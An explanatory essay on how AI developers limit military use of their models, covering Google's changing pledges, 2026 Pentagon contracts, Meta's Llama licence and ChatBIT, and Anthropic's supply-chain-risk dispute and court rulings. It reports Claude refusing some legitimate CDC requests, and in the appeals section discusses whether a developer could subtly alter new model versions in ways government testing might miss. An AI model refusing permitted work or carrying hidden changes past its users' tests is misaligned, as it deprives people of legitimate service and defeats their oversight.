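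If the ministry later gave the improved model to a civilian flood agency, the AI Act would apply for the first time. The scientists could have tried to prevent the download when they chose how to publish, either by vetting each user or by writing a licence that forbade military use. Vetting would have required a drought researcher in Kenya to apply for access too, and with a licence the scientists would have had little chance of finding out what a ministry ran on a classified network.

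## AI developers' own limits on military use

Companies have also made voluntary promises to keep their AI from being used by militaries. Google DeepMind, which developed GraphCast and AlphaFold, began with one of the broadest. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

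### Google's promises from 2014 to 2025

Press reports are the main evidence that DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google came with a condition on military use, because the companies never published the terms. If the condition was in the contract, the sellers could in principle have sued Google for breaking it. But the founders who stayed worked for Google, and the rest of DeepMind's staff had no agreement to enforce.

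Google made its next promise after employees protested against its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter opened by saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Several employees resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles. According to DatacenterDynamics, the principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

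Only Google could enforce these principles. Pichai had announced them in a blog post, so outsiders had no contract to sue under, and Google could reinterpret or change them at any time. The wording also allowed many military uses. A rainfall forecast, for example, can help an army fight, but its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In practice, managers' main reason to keep the promise was probably fear of another employee revolt.

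In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the division, signed a letter that opposed military contracts and cited Google's own principles, Time magazine reported that August. They were worried about Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate, cut off military users and set up a body to prevent such use in future. Some signatories told Time that they had received no meaningful response.

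On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development". Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who had reportedly secured the 2014 condition, was one of the two executives who signed the blog post containing that explanation. Google needed nobody's consent for the change. It removed the text that employees had been quoting to their managers, but did not commit the company to building weapons.

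### The classified contract of 2026

Five months later, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. This made them partners in adapting their models, whereas an ordinary software seller might have known little about what its customer was doing.

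The 2026 agreement extended Google's work to classified networks. On 27 April, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse such a deal. The next day, the press reported that Google had signed one, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Google's agreement with the Pentagon includes a clause, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, stating that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But another clause denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and Google must help change its safety settings and filters if the government asks. Lawyers who spoke to Fortune thought the first clause imposed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, which would leave only the Pentagon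 able to enforce Google's limits.

OpenAI's contract appears somewhat stricter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also thought the contract included a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and the rest could weaken the guarantee.

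Google's employees had much less influence than in 2018. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons. Layoffs had made employees more cautious, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures. Some staff had not heard of the deal, because the company had never clearly announced it internally.

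A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, announced his departure in July. Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic, alone among large AI companies, had refused.

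In October Sofia Liguori resigned too. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she called AI that decarbonises grids and protects ecosystems part of a "fantasy world". There is no sign that her grid software went to the military. She objected to what her employer was doing with its general models, and a scientist who works on something peaceful cannot easily influence that.

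Some internal review of military projects remains. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an ethics review. Google can still turn down a particular project, but it has much less control over how the Pentagon uses a general model once Google has supplied it.

### What a developer can enforce

A developer has the most control over a model it hosts, because it can block requests or close an account without going to court. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, so the company could have closed an army's account for that reason alone. It then dropped the general ban but kept a rule against using its service to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work, such as helping to secure important software, fitted its mission. The company could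 still block military customers, but its policy no longer excluded them. A year later, it agreed to supply its models to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests. This works wherever the model runs, but it can block legitimate requests too, because a soldier's question about explosives can look much like a terrorist's. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

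A developer that hosts its model loses most of its control when it delivers a copy to a classified network. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. The software records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company's limits on military use were therefore "purely contractual", in the court's words. Anthropic could withhold the next version or go to court, but it might never learn of a breach.

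Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can restrict military use only through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a language model whose weights it released in 2023, prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was intended for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said any such use was unauthorised, but it could not retrieve the weights, and a lawsuit against Chinese military researchers would have had little chance of stopping them. There is no public evidence that the Chinese army used ChatBIT in operations.

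Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then, the licence's ban on military use had mainly restrained users who cared about obeying it, such as American defence companies, and not the people who made ChatBIT. A licence is a weak tool even against domestic users. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and a copyright owner whose work the US government infringes can generally claim only money, not a court order to stop.

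Most specialised scientific models that militaries might want are in Llama's position or a weaker one, since GraphCast's licence never mentioned armed forces.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By early 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

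In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

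Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

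Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business, and signed a formal designation on 3 March.

The ban immediately affected civilian science. NASA ended at least some of its access to Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

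### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first.

The court thought the Pentagon's conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." The court also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. It added that the Pentagon could still buy AI from another company.

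The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good motives make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion.

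Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote off switch for Claude. The judges replied that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. That is true, and it is the best argument that some risk exists. But the California court had found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. Those tests would probably catch a model that openly refused military work, but they might miss a subtler change.

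Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and being designated a threat.

The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from defence work and keep it out, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

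### What Claude did in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, and the phase-out period allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By then Maven had become a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, and it reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

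It is not publicly known whether Claude helped choose the school as a target. Amodei said in June that he did not know either, according to The Next Web. That is believable, because the California court found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its model. Earlier, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that the company might interfere, but Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

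Anthropic's restrictions probably did not forbid using Claude to suggest targets for a person to approve. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that, according to the military, humans make the final decisions. The value of this check depends on how carefully they review the suggestions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposal, because with less time they may approve it automatically. Five seconds would still be too short to discover that an intelligence file is out of date.

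### Who should set the limits

The main argument against company limits is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Military commanders also have intelligence that a supplier never sees. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in a statement published by the institute that the terms of war belong to those "most accountable to the American people".

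Commanders also have a practical need to know before an operation what the software will do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. If his account is right, the offer was well meant but unworkable, because officers cannot plan an operation that depends on getting approval by phone.

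The counterargument is that a company that declines work has not taken command of anything. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems and then reserves a veto. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions in advance, the Pentagon had used Claude under them for two years, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many suppliers to choose from.

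A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where a product fails. An engine maker can refuse to certify its engine for a particular aircraft without deciding defence policy. This argument supports Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons better than its restriction on surveillance, which rests more on a political judgement about what the law should prohibit. That judgement may well be right. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

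The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject a contract whose terms it dislikes, but it does not justify trying to cut the supplier off from unrelated customers, which makes refusal too expensive for most companies. The argument would also be more convincing if elected representatives had set the limits. Congress could write rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance for all model suppliers, but Axios reported at the end of April 2026 that Congress was far from passing any.
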